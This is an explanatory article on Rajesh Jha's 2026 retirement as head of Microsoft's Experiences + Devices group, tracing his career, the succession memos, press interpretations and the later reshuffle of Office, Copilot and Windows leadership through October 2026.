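# Rajesh Jha's retirement from Microsoft in 2026

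## Rajesh Jha and the group he ran at Microsoft

Rajesh Jha is a software engineer and executive who joined Microsoft in 1990. From 2018 to 2026 he ran Experiences + Devices, the group that makes Office, Teams, Windows and Surface computers. He reported to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive since 2014. On 12 March 2026, Jha and Nadella told employees that Jha would give up the post on 1 July and stay on as an adviser (Jha and Nadella 2026, *Microsoft announces Experiences + Devices leadership changes*). By then his group also built most of the AI tools that Microsoft sells to businesses for office work.

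### The products and how they earn money

Office is a family of applications that includes Word for documents, Excel for spreadsheets, PowerPoint for slides and Outlook for email. Microsoft 365 is a subscription that combines these applications with cloud services, which run in Microsoft's data centres instead of on the customer's machines. Of these services, Exchange handles email and calendars, SharePoint and OneDrive store files, and Teams provides chat and video meetings. Microsoft first sold the package as Office 365, and older documents use that name.

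Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside these applications. It can draft a document, summarise a long email thread or analyse a spreadsheet, and businesses pay extra for it. Microsoft also has a free consumer chatbot called Copilot. The shared name causes a lot of confusion, and for two years different executives ran the two products.

A business pays for Microsoft 365 by the seat, which is one user's paid licence. Copilot is an add-on, so the customer needs the subscription first and then pays extra for each employee who gets the assistant. With made-up prices, a firm with 1,000 seats at $40 each pays $40,000 a month, and giving Copilot to 100 of those employees at $30 each adds $3,000. Microsoft can therefore grow by selling Copilot to existing customers, without finding new ones. Few had bought it by May 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that under 4.5% of 450 million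 Microsoft 365 customers paid for Copilot. Copilot also costs more to supply than a word processor, because every answer takes computing time in a data centre.

### From engineer to head of Office

Jha earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in 1988 and a master's at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1990, then went straight to Microsoft as a software design engineer. IIT Madras' award citation, *Shri. Rajesh Jha*, gives the fullest account of his early years there. He worked on several releases of Microsoft Works, a simpler office package for home users, and then on multimedia software. After that, he spent several years as a director of development on early versions of Microsoft's online services.

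By 2008 Jha was a corporate vice president in charge of Office Live, a set of Office-branded web services. That October, Terry Myerson, who ran Exchange, left to lead Windows Mobile (Suneja, 2008, *Exchange CVP Terry Myerson heads to Windows Mobile*). Microsoft's Exchange team announced that Jha would take on Exchange in addition to his existing job.

Many companies first dealt with the move from boxed software to the cloud through their email. Previously, a customer bought a version of Exchange or Office, installed it on its own machines and employed people to keep the email server running. It could then skip the next version or two. Microsoft earned a lump sum at each release and had to persuade the same customers to buy again a few years later. Under a subscription, Microsoft runs the servers, pays for the data centres and is responsible for outages. It can change the software at any time,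 and it collects money until the customer leaves. Income became steadier, and engineers who had shipped a product every few years now had to keep a service running day and night. The change also made it easier to introduce Copilot, because Microsoft could offer a new feature to existing subscribers without waiting for them to buy and install another version.

When Microsoft released a public test version of Exchange 2010 in 2009, Jha described it as the first server designed from the beginning to run both on customers' premises and as an online service. In an interview that spring, *Building Exchange 14: Service now, server later* (2009), he compared a big software project to a skyscraper under construction, which looks like dirt and scaffolding until it is finished. Two years later, the cloud was still only part of the business. Jha discussed its growing role in Exchange with Winstead (2011)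 in *Exchange 2010 Architecture*, but also stressed listening to what customers needed.

His responsibilities grew with the service. *Rajesh Jha is the corporate vice president for the Office 365, Exchange* (2011), a biography that a blog reposted in October 2011, describes him as leading worldwide development of Office 365, Exchange and the Forefront security products. At various points he also ran SharePoint, Outlook and the planning tool Project. Between February 2015 and April 2017, he announced on Microsoft's blog the purchase of five small companies, including the calendar maker Sunrise and Genee, whose software scheduled meetings.

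Jha joined Microsoft's top executives on 29 September 2016, when Qi Lu, the executive vice president who ran the Applications and Services Group, left to recover from health problems that followed an earlier injury. In an email reproduced in full in MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella's email to Microsoft employees* (2016), Nadella put Jha in charge of a new Office Product Group, made him a direct report and added him to the senior leadership team. Jha took over only part of Lu's group. Lu had also run the Bing search engine and the MSN web portal, according to CRN's *Microsoft Applications And Services Exec Qi Lu Steps Down For Reported Recuperation*. Nadella gave Bing to a new AI and research group under Harry Shum, while Jha got Office and, over the following weeks, the calling service Skype.

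### Experiences + Devices, 2018 to 2025

Eighteen months later Nadella (2018), in *Satya Nadella email to employees*, announced a much larger reorganisation. Myerson, by then head of Windows, was leaving the company, so for the second time in ten years Jha took over teams that Myerson had run. Nadella combined Windows, Office and hardware in one group under Jha because he reasoned that people now used several devices a day and wanted to continue the same work on each. Panos Panay led devices, Joe Belfiore the parts of Windows that users see, Brad Anderson the tools companies use to manage their employees' computers, and Kudo Tsunoda a team for new experiences. Jha's existing Office Product Group made up the rest.

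Nadella gave Jha only part of Windows. The engineers who built its underlying platform went to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, which was part of a parallel group under Scott Guthrie. For seven years, Jha's group designed what Windows users saw while Guthrie's built much of the underlying software. Windows Central's *Microsoft conducts major Windows reorg in effort to build an agentic OS* reported that most of those engineers returned in September 2025. The teams for the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, stayed with Azure.

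The group's boundaries changed in other ways too. Panay left in September 2023, and Microsoft divided his job between Pavan Davuluri, who took the hardware, and Mikhail Parakhin, who took Windows and already ran Bing, the Edge browser and the consumer Copilot. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, to head a new organisation for consumer AI. Nadella (2024) announced in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* that Parakhin and his whole team would move to the new organisation. Jha kept the Copilot for Microsoft 365.

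Windows was part of that transfer for about a week. Jha then brought it back and joined it with hardware under Davuluri, in a memo available in Windows Central's *Microsoft once again merges Windows and Surface teams under new boss*. Search, maps, advertising and the web teams went to Suleyman permanently. GeekWire's 2026 report on the retirement still listed search among the group's products, a common description that is slightly out of date.

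### June 2025: the workplace Copilots come together

After Suleyman's arrival, three separate teams were building products with the Copilot name, as Warren described in July 2024 in *Inside Microsoft, nobody really owns Copilot*. Suleyman ran the consumer chatbot, and Jha's group built the Copilot inside the Office applications. The third set of products belonged to Charles Lamanna, who worked in Guthrie's cloud division and had just become head of a unit called Business & Industry Copilot. His engineers made assistants for sales and customer service staff, as well as Copilot Studio, which lets businesses build their own AI tools. Warren's sources spoke of competition brewing over the direction of Copilot, though not of open infighting.

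On 4 June 2025 Nadella put two of the three under Jha. Lamanna and his unit moved from Guthrie's division. They brought Dynamics 365, a line of software for sales and business planning (Day, 2025, *Microsoft's LinkedIn chief to run office group in AI shakeup*). In the same memo Nadella named Ryan Roslansky, the chief executive of Microsoft's professional network LinkedIn, as executive vice president for Office, in charge of Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and the Microsoft 365 Copilot application. Roslansky now reported to Jha for Office and to Nadella for LinkedIn, which stayed outside Jha's group.

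*Microsoft's LinkedIn chief is now running Office*, by Warren, includes the full memo in which Nadella argued for the change. His argument was about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks instead of answering one question. An agent that prepares a sales proposal might need the customer's record from Dynamics, past correspondence from Outlook and a template from Word. Nadella expected agents to do away with the old categories of business software, so it made little sense to keep those categories in different divisions. GeekWire also pointed to competition from Salesforce, Amazon and Google, which were all trying to put agents into business software.

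Nellis wrote in *LinkedIn CEO to take over Office, more AI duties* that the existing Office leaders Sumit Chauhan and Gaurav Sareen would report to Jha, while GeekWire and Warren wrote that they would report to Roslansky. GeekWire's version is more likely to be correct because GeekWire attributed it to the company. Either way, they remained in Jha's organisation, and from that summer he oversaw most of Microsoft's workplace AI.

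### The group in early 2026

CRN's *Microsoft's Rajesh Jha To Retire, CEO Satya Nadella Promotes Seven Executives* lists the posts Jha's senior people held when he announced his retirement. Chauhan's teams overlap with Roslansky's because she worked on the applications he oversaw.

| Leader | Post in March 2026 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Perry Clarke | President, Microsoft 365 Core | Infrastructure beneath the Microsoft 365 services |
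| Ryan Roslansky | Executive vice president, Office (also chief executive of LinkedIn) | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, the Microsoft 365 Copilot application |
| Charles Lamanna | President, Business & Industry Copilot | Dynamics 365, Copilot Studio, assistants for sales and service staff |
| Pavan Davuluri | President, Windows + Devices | Windows, Surface |
| Jeff Teper | President, Collaborative Apps and Platforms | Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive |
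| Sumit Chauhan | Corporate vice president | Product, design and engineering for the main Office applications |
| Kirk Koenigsbauer | Corporate vice president and chief operating officer | Operations of the group as a whole |

The group also had smaller products, such as the video editor Clipchamp and the image tool Designer. According to GeekWire, business sales of Microsoft 365 made up $63.5 billion of the company's $205.3 billion revenue in the nine months to March 2025.

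Much of Microsoft's AI work was outside Jha's group. Suleyman ran the consumer Copilot, including the version built into Windows, although Jha's group made Windows itself. GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, came from another division. The main models behind the group's own products came from OpenAI and later also from Anthropic. In his 2024 memo, Nadella had assigned AI partnerships and overall AI strategy to Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The split between consumer and workplace Copilot ended on 17 March, five days after the announcement of Jha's retirement, when Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (2026) set up a joint leadership team.

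### What Jha did and what his group did

Most of what people wrote about Jha in March 2026 concerns the move to the cloud, though they differed on how much credit to give him. Parker (2026), in *Microsoft's Experiences and Devices Vice President Set To Retire, Prompting Leadership Changes*, called him a central figure in it. Warren, slightly more cautiously, called him a big part of the team that moved Office. Business Today (2026) credited the group, under his leadership, with adding cloud and AI features. Nadella praised Jha's operational rigour and willingness to make hard strategic calls, but did not tie either to a product.

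The IIT Madras citation makes the strongest specific claim, crediting Jha with overseeing the early planning, execution and expansion of the services that became Office 365. But whole sentences of the citation match Microsoft's biography of him from its Ignite conference, so this looks more like the company's account than an independent one.

The dates support part of that claim. Jha had worked on internet services before he took over Exchange, and he was running Office 365 by October 2011. Exchange 2010 is weaker evidence, because he took over the team in October 2008, only months before the public test version came out. If its engineers had designed it from the beginning to run as an online service, they probably made that choice under Myerson. Jha finished the product and then ran the service at a much larger scale, a considerable achievement but a different one from having the idea.

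The public record on Copilot is thinner. In the Ignite biography, Microsoft credits Jha with leading the effort to bring Microsoft 365 Copilot to customers and adds that nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 were using Copilot. That figure doesn't measure how many employees at each company used it. PPC Land, citing a report in The Information, named Jha among the deputies who shared Nadella's worry that AI in Office was not automating work as promised. By the same account, Nadella was intervening in the details and complained in a Teams channel that new features for complex Excel work had not shipped fast enough. Nadella's involvement makes it harder to credit Jha alone for the product's successes or blame him alone for its delays.

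The decisions Jha issued under his own name were mostly about people and structure. The clearest example is his March 2024 memo, which combined Windows and hardware under Davuluri. Davuluri was still running both when Jha announced his retirement two years later.

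## The announcement of 12 March 2026 and how it was reported

Jha announced his retirement on the morning of Thursday 12 March 2026, in his last big memo to his group about organizational structure. Its subject line was "Organizing for the future and my transition". Microsoft published the memo the same day, together with a shorter message from Nadella. The two texts total fewer than 500 words, and most of the coverage drew on them.

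### Jha's memo

Jha, who was 60 according to GeekWire, wrote that he was retiring and would hand over on 1 July, then stay in an advisory role. The handover date was the first day of Microsoft's fiscal year 2027, and it left the group almost sixteen weeks to prepare.

Perry Clarke, Charles Lamanna, Pavan Davuluri and Ryan Roslansky would report directly to Nadella. Jha described all four as executive vice presidents (EVPs), the rank just below the chief executive. Clarke, Lamanna and Davuluri were promoted from president, but Roslansky had been an EVP since June 2025. He already reported to Nadella for LinkedIn and would now do so for Office too. CRN and Engadget's *Another longtime Microsoft executive is retiring* interpreted Jha's description as four promotions to EVP, although CRN's own list of the executives shows that Roslansky already held that rank.

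Jha announced three more promotions. Jeff Teper, who ran Teams and SharePoint, also became an EVP, and Sumit Chauhan and Kirk Koenigsbauer rose from corporate vice president to president. In the memo, Jha did not include Teper among the people who would report to Nadella, and he did not say who would manage any of the three.

Jha acknowledged this. He and his leadership team would use the time until June to settle the details, including the organisation's structure, its routine of meetings and reviews, and "decision ownership", meaning who has the final word on what. He wanted to keep changes to a minimum and not lose momentum. It is a little surprising that these details were still unsettled, because Jha wrote in the same memo that he and Nadella had been working on the succession "for some time". They seem to have chosen the people first and left the division of their jobs for later, although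 they may have kept a finished plan to themselves.

### SFI, QEI and Copilot

Jha also told the group that its priorities around "SFI, QEI, and Copilot" were unchanged. He didn't spell out the abbreviations, which his employees knew.

SFI is the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that Microsoft started in November 2023. In June of that year, investigators had discovered a break-in at Exchange Online. According to TechRepublic, hackers linked to the Chinese government had accessed US government emails. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable, and it criticised Microsoft's corporate culture for giving too little priority to security investment and risk management. Jha had a connection to the subject as a former head of Exchange.

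Microsoft's November progress report, *Securing our future* (2025), puts the work on the programme at the equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full time. VentureBeat's summary of Nadella's 2025 letter to shareholders gave 34,000. These figures measure total working time, presumably across many teams, rather than the size of a security department. According to the progress report, sign-in methods that resist phishing covered 99.6% of employees and devices, and Microsoft's rate of finding and fixing live passwords and keys in its code was 99.5%. Jha's teams did part of this work. Windows and Surface engineers extended the use of passkeys, which replace passwords, and the Microsoft 365 teams created a separate administrator role for AI.

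QEI stands for "Quality Excellence Initiative", the name Nadella used in a message to employees in February 2026 and the one that appears in Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). CRN used the correct name, but Parker expanded it as "Quality Engineering Initiative", an easy mistake to make because Nadella's February message was about a new job in engineering quality. There is much less public detail about QEI than about SFI. Nadella wrote that QEI had increased accountability and sped up progress on engineering objectives, so that Microsoft's products would be durable and of high quality, but he gave no figures.

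In the shareholder letter, Nadella named security, quality and AI innovation as the company's core priorities, and Jha's three priorities match them. Jha was therefore telling his group that it would keep following company policy. That may have reassured employees, but outsiders could learn very little from it about the group's plans.

### Nadella's message and two earlier handovers

In his message, Nadella called Jha a constant throughout his own time at Microsoft, which began in 1992, and placed him in the "pantheon" of leaders who had shaped the company. He also thanked Jha for what he had personally learned from him. His only comment on the future was that Microsoft had talent and a clear sense of purpose. He did not name the successors or explain why he wanted four people reporting to him instead of one.

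Less than three weeks earlier, Nadella had been far more specific about Phil Spencer, the head of Microsoft's Xbox and games business, who was retiring after 38 years. Nadella (2026) began *Asha Sharma named EVP and CEO, Microsoft Gaming* with the successor and her qualifications. He then credited Spencer with nearly tripling the size of the business and helping to shape strategy through the purchases of Activision Blizzard, ZeniMax and Minecraft. Spencer wrote in an accompanying message that he and Nadella had first discussed his leaving the previous autumn. Sarah Bond, whom Engadget described as Spencer's expected successor, left Microsoft as part of the same change.

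Charlie Bell's move came first, on 4 February. Bell had run Microsoft's security organisation since joining from Amazon in 2021. In *Updates in two of our core priorities*, Nadella (2026) explained that Bell wanted to stop leading an organisation and work as an individual contributor engineer. Bell's new job was to work on engineering quality with Scott Guthrie and Mala Anand, who was responsible for customer experience. Hayete Gallot, who had previously spent more than 15 years at Microsoft, returned from Google Cloud to take over security.

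GeekWire counted Bell's move among the exits from the senior leadership team, while CRN described his new job as an EVP post. Nadella said Bell would still report to him but did not mention Bell's rank. Bell stayed at Microsoft, so headlines about three departures in five weeks would overstate what happened.

| | Charlie Bell | Phil Spencer | Rajesh Jha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 4 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 |
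| Reason given | Wanted to return to engineering | Wanted to step back and start a new chapter | Retirement, with no reason for the timing |
| Start of planning | "For some time" | Autumn 2025 | "For some time" |
| Who took over | Hayete Gallot | Asha Sharma | Four executives, with the division of work still open |
| What he did next | Engineering quality, reporting to Nadella | Adviser through the summer | Adviser, with no tasks or end date given |

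Jha's lack of explanation is not a sign of a quarrel, because it wouldn't be surprising for a 60-year-old to retire after 35 years, and Spencer gave hardly more of a reason. Having no single successor is more unusual, since Gallot and Sharma each took over a whole organisation.

Jha's advisory role is the hardest part to assess because neither he nor Nadella specified whom he would advise, on what or for how long. How much Microsoft lost on 1 July depends partly on how active an adviser he became, since a former executive who attends product reviews for a year can pass on far more of what he knows than one who takes an occasional phone call.

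His statement that the succession had been in the works "for some time" is weak evidence of long planning, because the phrase seems to be a stock one at Microsoft. Nadella used the same words about Bell, and Terry Myerson wrote in his 2018 farewell email that he and Nadella had been discussing his exit "for some time" (Fortune, 2018).

The appointments of the previous year are a better clue to whether the succession was planned. Roslansky and Lamanna joined Jha's group in June 2025, and Davuluri became president of Windows + Devices that September. These changes could well fit a plan by Nadella to prepare several people to take over from Jha, but the reason he gave for the June reorganisation was the rise of AI agents, not succession. Months of planning are plausible, but there is not enough public evidence to confirm or rule them out.

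### What a company's own memo can prove

The memos are the best available evidence of who would get which title and when Jha would leave, because Microsoft makes those decisions itself and employees would soon notice any errors. They are much weaker evidence of why Jha was leaving or how well he had prepared his successors.

One way to judge each sentence is to ask whether Jha or Nadella would have written it even if it were untrue. Jha is unlikely to have named 1 July if he had planned to stay until December. But he would have expressed confidence in his successors even if he had doubts, and Nadella would have praised him even after a bad year. Both men knew that customers, investors and reporters would read what they wrote.

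There is little reason to doubt that Jha intended to minimise changes, as he promised. But keeping that promise depended on Nadella's willingness to leave the new structure alone, and by July Jha would no longer be running the group.

### How the press read it

Reuters published the most neutral account. Singh (2026), in *Microsoft’s Rajesh Jha, head of experiences and devices unit, to retire*, called Jha a key executive, summarised the memo and mentioned Spencer's retirement the month before. The article showed that Microsoft had planned a succession and listed the promotions of Teper, Chauhan and Koenigsbauer, but it left out the main successors, the four executives who would report to Nadella.

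GeekWire also followed the memos closely, but it interpreted the changes as Nadella reshaping the leadership around a broader group of direct reports, with AI and Copilot among the top priorities. It cited no source for this. The published appointments support the part about direct reports. Nadella would lose Jha and gain Clarke, Lamanna and Davuluri, a net increase of two, since Roslansky already reported to him for LinkedIn. Gallot's arrival added another, because Bell continued to report to Nadella in his new job.

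Other reporters differed on whether Microsoft still needed to replace Jha. Parker wrote that the company had not yet named a direct replacement, which suggests one might follow. Engadget wrote that four members of Jha's team would move up instead. That account fits the memo better, since Jha presented the four as the result of the succession planning and did not mention a search for anyone else.

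In the advertising trade press, MediaPost's *Microsoft Reshuffles Ad Parent Division, Jha To Retire* gave a less common interpretation. It described the change as mainly about engineering and internal efficiency, and as an indirect sign that Microsoft Advertising would operate differently. The emphasis on efficiency is reasonable, since much of Jha's memo was about decisions and working routines, but the link to advertising is doubtful because his group had lost the advertising teams to Suleyman two years earlier.

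Singh, GeekWire, CRN, Engadget and Parker relied on the published messages and on public information about the executives' careers. None cited anyone inside Microsoft speaking about Jha's decision. CRN asked the company for further comment but published none.

Given his reported worry about AI in Office, Nadella might have wanted a change of leadership. The long notice and the advisory role make a sudden dismissal unlikely. They do not rule out a negotiated exit, since a company would offer much the same terms to a senior executive whom it wanted to leave amicably. But none of these five reports contains any evidence that Nadella pushed Jha out, and his reported worry about AI in Office does not show that he did.

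### A significant loss or a chance to refocus?

CNBC's Jordan Novet called the exit a significant loss at a time when Microsoft was both collaborating and competing with Anthropic and OpenAI. In January, Anthropic had released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, which set off fears that such agents would undercut companies that sell software by subscription. On 9 March, three days before Jha's memo, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, which it had built on Anthropic's agent, and so was buying technology from a company whose own product threatened Office.

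Even at a bad time, losing Jha would be significant only if he had done something in these relationships that his successors would do worse. There are reasons to doubt that he did. Kevin Scott, not Jha, was responsible for AI partnerships, and Lamanna, who helped to announce Copilot Cowork, was staying.

Novet still has a good argument. Jha was the only person below Nadella with authority over Office, Windows and most of the workplace AI products at once. If the Office team and Lamanna's team disagreed about which of them should build a particular agent, Jha could decide. His successors would have authority only over their own parts. The effects of losing a single decision-maker would be hard to see from outside and might take months to show up as delays or as two teams building the same thing.

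Scott Bickley, an advisory fellow at the IT consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, thought that splitting the job could help. His comments appeared on 13 March in *Microsoft shuffles leadership as Copilot and AI agents reshape its core products* (2026). He saw Jha's retirement as a chance for Microsoft to reshape and refocus its leadership while carrying out its existing roadmap. He argued that Copilot, Windows, Office and Microsoft 365 had grown so large and complex that it was "debatable" whether one person could run them all. He thought that having several experienced leaders should let Microsoft move faster and stay focused on its main products. He expected corporate customers to see changes in Microsoft's operations but little change in its product strategy.

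This is an outside analyst's judgment, based on the size of the job. Bickley gave no figures and cited no one inside Microsoft. The article expressed more doubt, noting that Microsoft had not made clear what each successor would be responsible for and that so many leaders might pull in different directions. It attributed the case for the split to "some industry watchers" but quoted only Bickley in support.

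Bickley is probably right that four leaders can each give their products more attention than one could. His argument is strongest if the products can develop fairly independently, but Nadella had justified the June 2025 reorganisation on nearly the opposite view. Nine months later he was splitting Jha's job among four people who would have only him as a common manager.

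## Who took over, and how the jobs were divided again by October 2026

Of Jha's four successors, only Pavan Davuluri, who ran Windows and Surface, had much the same job in October as in March. Charles Lamanna now ran most of what Jha had run, Perry Clarke had moved from running a large engineering unit to a job in systems architecture, and Ryan Roslansky was about to leave Microsoft. Jacob Andreou, who came from outside Jha's group, was in charge of the parts of Copilot that users see.

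### 17 March: one organisation for both Copilots

Five days after Jha's announcement, Nadella told employees he was combining Suleyman's consumer Copilot with the business Copilot from Jha's group. In the messages Microsoft published that day, Nadella divided the combined work into four "pillars": the Copilot experience, the Copilot platform, the Microsoft 365 applications and the AI models. The experience is roughly what people see and use, and the platform is the shared software underneath.

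Andreou took over the experience for consumers and businesses, as an executive vice president reporting to Nadella. He had worked for about eight years at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and had joined Microsoft only in 2025, to run product and growth in Suleyman's organisation. Nadella put Roslansky, Clarke and Lamanna in charge of the applications and the platform, but did not say how the three would divide the work.

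Suleyman moved to building models. He wrote that he wanted to put all his energy into "superintelligence", a term for AI that surpasses human abilities, and to deliver models for Microsoft's products over the next five years. One purpose was to make AI cheaper to supply at very large scale. Despite this stated focus, he kept some involvement in Copilot. Andreou still had a secondary reporting line to him, and Suleyman planned to help with all areas of product strategy.

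Andreou, Roslansky, Lamanna, Clarke and Suleyman formed a Copilot Leadership Team, which was to spend the next few weeks aligning their organisations. Jha was not on it, and neither Nadella nor Suleyman mentioned him, although he would manage three of its five members for another fifteen weeks. Two groups were therefore planning the same teams' future. Jha's leadership team was working to settle the succession by June, while the Copilot team was working out who would build what.

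Nadella wrote that he and Suleyman had been working towards the plan "for some time", the same phrase Jha had used about the succession. If both statements are true, Nadella probably knew on 12 March that someone from outside Jha's group would take over one of its most important products. Jha had promised only that the group's priorities would stay the same, so his memo did not contradict this, but it gave employees an incomplete account of who would take over from him.

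By the summer, Andreou oversaw more than 11,000 people, according to a Fortune profile summarised by Constantin (2026) in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*. He had merged the consumer and business teams and dropped duplicate versions of Copilot.

### April and May: Teams, SharePoint and the shared infrastructure move

Roslansky gave up one of his two jobs, probably in late April, when Dan Shapero, LinkedIn's chief operating officer, replaced him as its chief executive. Shapero reported to Roslansky, who therefore still oversaw LinkedIn. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, dated the change to April, and Warren (2026), in *Microsoft’s Office and LinkedIn chief now runs Teams in latest reshuffle*, wrote on 6 May that it had happened the week before. Windows Report's *LinkedIn’s Former CEO, Ryan Roslansky,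 Reportedly Now Heads Microsoft Teams* gave its own publication date, which looks like a mistake.

The larger changes came in the first week of May. Warren drew on unnamed sources and an internal memo for most of the details. Roslansky took over Teams from Jeff Teper, who had run it alongside SharePoint and OneDrive, and combined it with Office in a new Work Experiences Group.

Lamanna gained more. His new organisation, called Copilot, Agents and Platform, kept Dynamics 365 and added three teams:

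- Microsoft 365 Core, the infrastructure that Clarke had run for nearly a decade
- OneDrive and SharePoint
- Data Platform and Growth, under Kirk Koenigsbauer

Teper and Koenigsbauer now reported to Lamanna, and Teper had the title of executive vice president of apps and agents. When Jha promoted both men in March, he had not said who would manage them.

Lamanna's organisation also included BizChat, the chat assistant that businesses get with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Andreou was responsible for those businesses' Copilot experience, so it is unclear from outside how the two men divided the work. One may have handled the interface and the other the software behind it, as Nadella's pillars suggest.

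The evidence suggests that the May changes were more likely Jha and his team finishing the succession plan than Nadella abandoning it. Jha had told employees that he would settle the details by June, and he wrote the memo that described Clarke's new job. The new structure took effect almost two months before he left his post, while he could still deal with problems. Lamanna, Davuluri, Clarke and Roslansky were to start reporting to Nadella on 30 June.

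### 1 October: Roslansky announces his exit

In his Office role, Roslansky had reported to Nadella for three months when Microsoft announced that he was leaving. He had run the Office applications for sixteen months and Teams for five. He would advise Nadella until the end of the calendar year, a clearer arrangement than Jha's, which had no end date and no named person to advise.

Part of Roslansky's reason was where he lived. According to Millward, he wrote that leading the next phase well would mean "being in Redmond full time, every day". Microsoft's headquarters are in Redmond, near Seattle, but his family lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, where his youngest daughter had just started high school. He did not say what he would do next.

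This explanation is believable because it involves a specific obstacle, and colleagues would have known if his family lived somewhere else. It does not show whether he would have moved for a different job, or whether anyone had recently told him he could no longer do this one from California.

Nadella wrote that Roslansky "leaves the organization in a strong position". He credited Roslansky and his team with bringing product, engineering and design work together, and pointed to the strong response to the previous week's Copilot overhaul. This general praise, like his praise of Jha in March, is weak evidence, but his description of the plan is more informative. He wanted Copilot to become a new "OS for work" (an operating system, in the loose sense of the place where people start every task), with Copilot and Office each built into the other.

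Microsoft did not appoint another head of Office at Roslansky's level. Sumit Chauhan and Lan Ye moved to Lamanna's team, and Jon Friedman, the chief design officer for Microsoft 365, moved to Andreou's. Chauhan had been at Microsoft for about 30 years, Friedman for about 23 and Ye for about 14. Shapero stayed in charge of LinkedIn.

Jha promoted Chauhan to president in March, but Millward described her as executive vice president of the Office Product Group since May. She may have been promoted twice in two months, or Millward may have got her title wrong. The group has the same name as the one Nadella created for Jha in 2016.

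Ye worked on Teams and the planning tool Planner. On her LinkedIn page, she says she increased the use of Teams about tenfold during the pandemic, from 20 million to more than 300 million monthly users, though those figures amount to a fifteenfold rise.

By then Lamanna ran almost all of Jha's old group except Windows, Surface, design and the parts of Copilot that users see. The table lists the most senior executive for each part, below Jha in March and below Nadella after Jha left.

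| Part of the group | 12 March | After the May changes | After 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Office applications | Roslansky | Roslansky | Lamanna, with Chauhan under him |
| Teams | Teper | Roslansky | Lamanna, with Ye under him |
| SharePoint and OneDrive | Teper | Lamanna | Lamanna |
| Microsoft 365 Core | Clarke | Lamanna | Lamanna |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot application | Roslansky | Andreou for the experience, Lamanna for the platform | Andreou for the experience, Lamanna for the platform |
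| Dynamics 365 and Copilot Studio | Lamanna | Lamanna | Lamanna |
| Windows and Surface | Davuluri | Davuluri | Davuluri |

*The kingdom of Charles the L* (Niiranen, 2026) traces Lamanna's rise from MetricsHub, a start-up that Microsoft bought in 2013, through about five years in the cloud division. By March 2018 Lamanna was general manager of two tools that let office workers build simple applications and automate routine tasks with little programming. He then took over Microsoft's whole line of business applications. Niiranen, a consultant who specialises in the two tools, has followed Lamanna's work since 2018 and plainly admires him, so his view that Lamanna could succeed Nadella is best treated as an enthusiast's guess. But his timeline relies mostly on Microsoft's announcements and press reports, and it matches Warren's and Millward's reporting.

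### Clarke, Davuluri and Jha after the handover

When Microsoft 365 Core went to Lamanna, Clarke became chief technology officer of Application Systems. In the memo that Warren quoted, Jha wrote that Clarke would work on the architecture of Microsoft 365 and Copilot and on how it fits with AI models, the Azure cloud and computer chips. Each Copilot answer uses all of these, so a change in one can affect the answer's speed and cost.

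Clarke had a broader subject in his new job but no longer ran the unit he had led for years. Charlie Bell had asked for a similar move a few months earlier, when he gave up Microsoft's security organisation, but Warren did not report whether Clarke had asked for his. Millward did not mention Clarke among the October changes, so Clarke was presumably still in the post.

Davuluri kept Windows and Surface and gained a small team in May. The team came from Intentional Software, which Microsoft bought in 2017, and included that company's founder, Charles Simonyi, who had overseen the creation of Word and Excel during an earlier spell at Microsoft. In September, Foley (2026) interviewed Davuluri in *Microsoft 2.5* about rebuilding Windows so that AI agents can work on it alongside people. They also discussed his commitment to making Windows more reliable and the customer backlash in November 2025,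 after he described it as an "agentic OS". He had faced both the backlash and the reliability problems before Jha retired.

Jha gave up his post on 1 July. Since then, neither he nor Microsoft seems to have disclosed any details of his work as an adviser, and the press does not seem to have reported a new job. It is therefore unclear how much he helped his successors.

### Other people who left

In September, the technical lead of Agent Mode in Word, a feature that uses AI to carry out longer writing and editing tasks, left Jha's old group to start an AI company. *Tech Moves* reported the departure on 18 September (Bishop, 2026). It looks like a real loss for Word, because agents were central to Microsoft's plans for Office. But such departures are ordinary in 2026, because engineers who have built agents have good reasons to start companies whoever runs Office.

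Windows Central's *Microsoft’s Copilot marketing chief is leaving* reported that another 35-year veteran was leaving. Several corporate vice presidents also left in the autumn. Ravi Vedula retired (Stiffler and Bishop, 2026, *Tech Moves*), and Mazhar Mohammed left for Amazon's cloud business after more than 33 years (Stiffler, 2026, *Tech Moves*).

Senior people were also leaving parts of Microsoft that Jha had never run. Dave Citron, a product leader in Microsoft's consumer AI organisation, became chief product officer of the mapping company Niantic Spatial (Bishop, 2026, *Tech Moves*, 25 September). Frank Shaw, the head of communications, was leaving after nearly 30 years (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft head of communications Frank Shaw leaving after nearly 30 years*). Peter Lee, a former head of Microsoft Research, announced his exit in the same week as Roslansky (Stiffler, 2026, *Microsoft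 executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*).

A list like this cannot show that Jha's retirement made people leave. Microsoft had 223,000 employees in June 2026, and GeekWire's *Tech Moves* column covers notable job changes in the region, so it would list some at Microsoft in most years. A better test would compare the rate of departures from Office before and after March with the rate in the rest of the company, but Microsoft has apparently not published the figures needed.

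### The voluntary exit programmes

Microsoft also paid people to leave in 2026, in two company programmes that covered far more than Jha's old group.

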